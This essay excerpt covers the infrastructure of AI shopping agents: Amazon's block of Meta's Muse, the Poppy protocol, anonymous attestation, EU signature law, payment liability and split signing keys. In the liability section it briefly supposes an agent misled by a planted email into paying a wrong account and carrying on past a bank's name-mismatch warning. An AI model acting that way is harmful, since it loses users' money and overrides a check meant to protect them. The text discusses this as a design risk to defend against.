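Services can also exclude agents without attestation. In September 2026, Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's new personal agent, from shopping on its site. *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Amazon had first asked Meta to remove the site from Muse entirely, and that it cited security, privacy and transparency. *Amazon Blocks Shoppers From Using New Meta Agent* (MediaPost, 2026) reports that Meta had refused. *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that Amazon also planned to block agents from Google and OpenAI.

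Amazon's security concern is plausible, since an agent signed in as a customer can do whatever the customer can. But Amazon also has its own shopping assistant, and Bishop describes the block as part of a fight over who controls the customer relationship. A signed mandate could have shown Amazon that a customer had authorised Muse, but it would not have obliged Amazon to give Muse access.

Two weeks later, on 6 October, Sierra, which makes customer-service agents, announced the Personal Agent Protocol with Meta. The partners named at launch included Shopify, Stripe and Walmart, but not Amazon. The protocol, nicknamed Poppy, works like this:

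1. A company publishes a file that lists what agents may do on its site and how they can connect.
2. The agent reads the file and can carry out tasks open to guests, such as checking stock.
3. If a task needs an account, the user signs in on the company's own page and chooses whether the agent may view the account or also make changes.

Personal Agent Protocol's *An open protocol for every company and every personal agent* describes a hotel where any agent may search for rooms but needs the user's approval to book one. This gives users more choice than blocking agents completely or giving them complete access, but the company still decides which choices to offer.

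The permissions are also broad. The October draft offered only read-only or write access and left finer limits for later, according to *Poppy (Personal Agent Protocol)* (2026), from the independent tracker poppy.md. Write access to a bank account would cover payments to both 4417 and 9052. Version 1.0 followed in November, but *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개* (2026), a Korean report, lists signed approvals and payments tied to them as future work. Every Shopify shop now publishes a Poppy file automatically, but the three shops checked for that report on 17 November still used version 0.4, which doesn't work with agents built only for 1.0.

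The default permissions may matter more than which permissions users could choose. Neely (2026), in *Sierra Personal Agent Protocol*, expects most customers to accept whatever permissions a service recommends, which would give considerable power to whoever sets the defaults.

### One attestation key at two services

Attestation can also compromise users' privacy. If a phone uses the same attestation key everywhere, the public half of that key identifies the phone like a serial number. A pharmacy and an insurer could compare their records and discover that one phone had contacted both, even if its owner gave them different names.

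Wiser and colleagues anticipated this problem and wanted browsers to keep each site's tokens separate. For agents, Ganesan proposes a different signing key for each service, and *PACT* (2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, proposes a different identifier for each. Neither approach works if one attestation key certifies all the signing keys or identifiers. Makers of FIDO security keys avoid this by giving the same attestation key to at least 100,000 devices. But if a thief extracts the key from one device, revoking it affects all the others.

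In 2004, Ernie Brickell, Jan Camenisch and Liqun Chen published a more ambitious solution called direct anonymous attestation. It lets a chip prove that it is genuine without showing which chip it is:

1. The chip creates a secret number *f* and proves to an issuer, such as its manufacturer, that it is genuine. The issuer signs a credential for *f* without learning *f*.
2. When the chip contacts a service, it derives a number *B* from the service's name and computes a pseudonym, *N* = *B*^*f*, in a mathematical group where nobody knows a practical way to recover *f* from *N*.
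3. The chip signs its attestation with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that it has a valid credential for the same *f* without revealing either.
4. The service checks the proof with the issuer's public key.

The bank gets the same *N* each time, so it can recognise a returning phone. The insurer gets a different *N*, and the two companies cannot match the two values. If the chip uses a random *B* each time, not even a single service can link two visits from the same phone.

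Revocation is harder with anonymous keys. Once someone publishes a stolen *f*, every service can compute *B*^*f* and reject the matching pseudonym. Until then, the thief can use *f* to make fake devices look genuine. A service can notice an unusually active pseudonym only if pseudonyms are fixed rather than random.

Other information can also identify the device. Suppose ten million chips share an issuer, but only one in 100,000 runs a particular version of an agent. An attestation that includes that version narrows the search to 100 devices, and an internet or delivery address may then identify the exact one. A bank already knows its customers, so anonymity adds little there. Anonymity is more useful when an agent is only comparing prices, although the agent's provider may still see every service the agent visits.

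Anonymous attestation also leaves control with the issuer. If the issuer rejects a device, its user is still locked out. Manufacturers can also abandon the method. Intel used a version of it for SGX but retired the supporting service in 2025, and the replacement uses ordinary signatures with certificates that identify the machine.

### Sole control and the provider's signature

European law has a test for who controls a signing key. Under the eIDAS regulation of 2014, the signer of an advanced electronic signature must be able to use the key, with a high level of confidence, under their "sole control". The signer doesn't have to possess the key. Remote signing services keep it in their own hardware and meet the test in roughly this way:

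1. The user signs in with strong authentication and approves a document.
2. The user's device sends activation data tied to the document's hash and to that user's key.
3. Protected code in the provider's hardware checks the data and only then signs.

If the hardware works as certified, the provider's staff cannot sign on their own. The test therefore concerns who can use the key, wherever it is stored. A user who activates the key for one order or mandate should pass. A user who gives an agent everything it needs to activate the key at any time probably no longer has sole control. The regulation does not mention AI agents, so a court would have to decide.

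In AP2, an agent's provider can sign a mandate for the user. Banks and merchants may accept the mandate if the provider is on "a trust list of Agent Providers". In European terms, the provider's signature resembles an electronic seal, which an organisation uses to vouch for the origin and integrity of data. The signature proves that the provider said the user approved the mandate, but not that the user actually approved it.

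The difference matters in a dispute. Suppose the mandate names the account ending in 9052, but the user insists that the screen showed 4417. AP2 allows one company to play every role, so the same company may have supplied the agent, the screen and the wallet. All the evidence would then come from a company that might have to pay. The provider could strengthen the record by having the user sign the mandate's hash with a passkey, but the user would still depend on the provider's screen to see what they were signing.

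Users could sign mandates directly with the EU's digital identity wallet instead of relying on the provider's signature. EU law requires every member state to offer a wallet by the end of 2026, under the user's sole control and with free electronic signatures for private use. *EUDI Wallet provides baseline target for standards to enable agentic commerce* (McConvey, 2026) reports that the FIDO Alliance and WE BUILD, an EU-funded group that tests uses of the wallet, regard it as a foundation for trust in agents. This is not the EU's official position. As of early December 2026, the EU does not appear to have published rules on whether an agent may use a wallet for its owner.

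The wallet's user can have sole control in law and still depend on another company in practice. Consumer Rights Wiki reports that the wallet's Android app requires Google's Play Integrity, which excludes GrapheneOS users. *Do not add Google Play Integrity integration* makes a similar complaint about the EU's age-verification project. Each country can build its own wallet, so the final requirements may differ.

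### Who pays for an unwanted purchase?

AP2 explains how to check the signed records in a dispute but leaves the rules for resolving it to others. Neely similarly criticizes Poppy for setting out how agents gain access but not who is responsible for their mistakes. Both matters therefore depend on existing law, which predates such agents.

Under the EU's current payment rules, a bank must normally refund a payment that the customer did not authorise. The customer may have to bear up to 50 euros of the loss, or all of it if they acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. If the customer authorised the payment, a bank that followed the account number in the order has generally met its obligations. These rules suggest the following results for agents.

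| What happened | Probable result in the EU |
|---|---|
| A thief copied the user's key and signed a payment | Unauthorised, so the bank refunds it, less up to 50 euros |
| The mandate named 4417, but the bank paid 9052 | Outside the user's consent, so the bank should refund it |
| The mandate named only the supplier, and the agent supplied 9052 | Open to dispute, because the user consented to the supplier and the bank followed the account number |
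| The user read and approved 9052 | Authorised, so the user usually bears the loss unless the bank can recover the money |
| The agent bought the wrong shoes within the mandate | Authorised, but a consumer can usually return an online purchase within 14 days |

Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have also had to compare the payee's name with the name on the account and warn the payer if they differ. The check would probably expose the planted email, unless the attacker had opened an account under a similar name. But a misled agent might receive the warning and continue, which would weaken the user's claim to a refund. The bank should send the warning to the user's phone, or the agent runtime should treat a mismatch as a refusal.

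In the United States, a user who gives an agent a bank password may lose some protection for transfers the agent makes. If a customer gives a person the means to access an account, federal rules generally do not treat that person's transfers as unauthorised until the customer tells the bank to stop accepting them. Courts have not yet settled whether an AI agent counts as such a person.

### User-held, provider-held and shared keys

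Between a key on the user's phone and one on a provider's server, there is a third option in which each holds part of the key. In a Schnorr signature, a common type that suits this arrangement, the signer computes

*s* = *k* + *e* · *sk* mod *n*

where *k* is a fresh secret number, *e* is a hash that depends on the message, and *n* is a public constant. If *sk* = *sk*₁ + *sk*₂ and *k* = *k*₁ + *k*₂, the phone and the provider can each compute

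*s*ᵢ = *k*ᵢ + *e* · *sk*ᵢ mod *n*

and add the results to get *s*. Neither learns the other's part, and neither can sign alone. Practical versions add steps to stop one side from cheating when it chooses its *k*. They can also create three parts, any two of which are enough to sign, and leave the third with a recovery service.

| | User-held | Provider-held | Shared, two of three |
|---|---|---|---|
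| Recovery | The user registers a new key with each service or restores a synced copy | The provider checks the user's identity and restores access | The two remaining parts can replace a lost one |
| Revocation | The user has to tell each service | The provider can stop the agent at once, but can also cut off the user | The phone and the recovery service can replace the provider's part |
| Privacy | Separate keys can keep services from linking the user | The provider can see every mandate | The provider usually sees what it helps to sign |
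| Liability | The signature is strong evidence, including against the user | The provider has vouched for the user's consent and is easier to hold responsible | The record shows that two parties took part, but not who was misled |

A thief who steals a provider's mandate key can forge approvals for all its customers, whereas stealing a user-held key only lets them impersonate one person. Splitting the key prevents a dishonest or hacked provider from signing alone, but the provider could still collude with the recovery service.

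The usual argument against user-held keys is that they are hard to recover if lost, but this matters less for signing than for encryption. Someone who loses an encryption key may lose their files for good, whereas a lost signing key can be replaced, and old signatures remain valid because anyone can still check them with the old public key. For payments, the bank can verify the customer's identity, cancel the lost phone's key and accept a new one. The bank's recovery process is therefore as important as the phone's chip, because an attacker who persuades the help desk to register a new phone doesn't need the old one.
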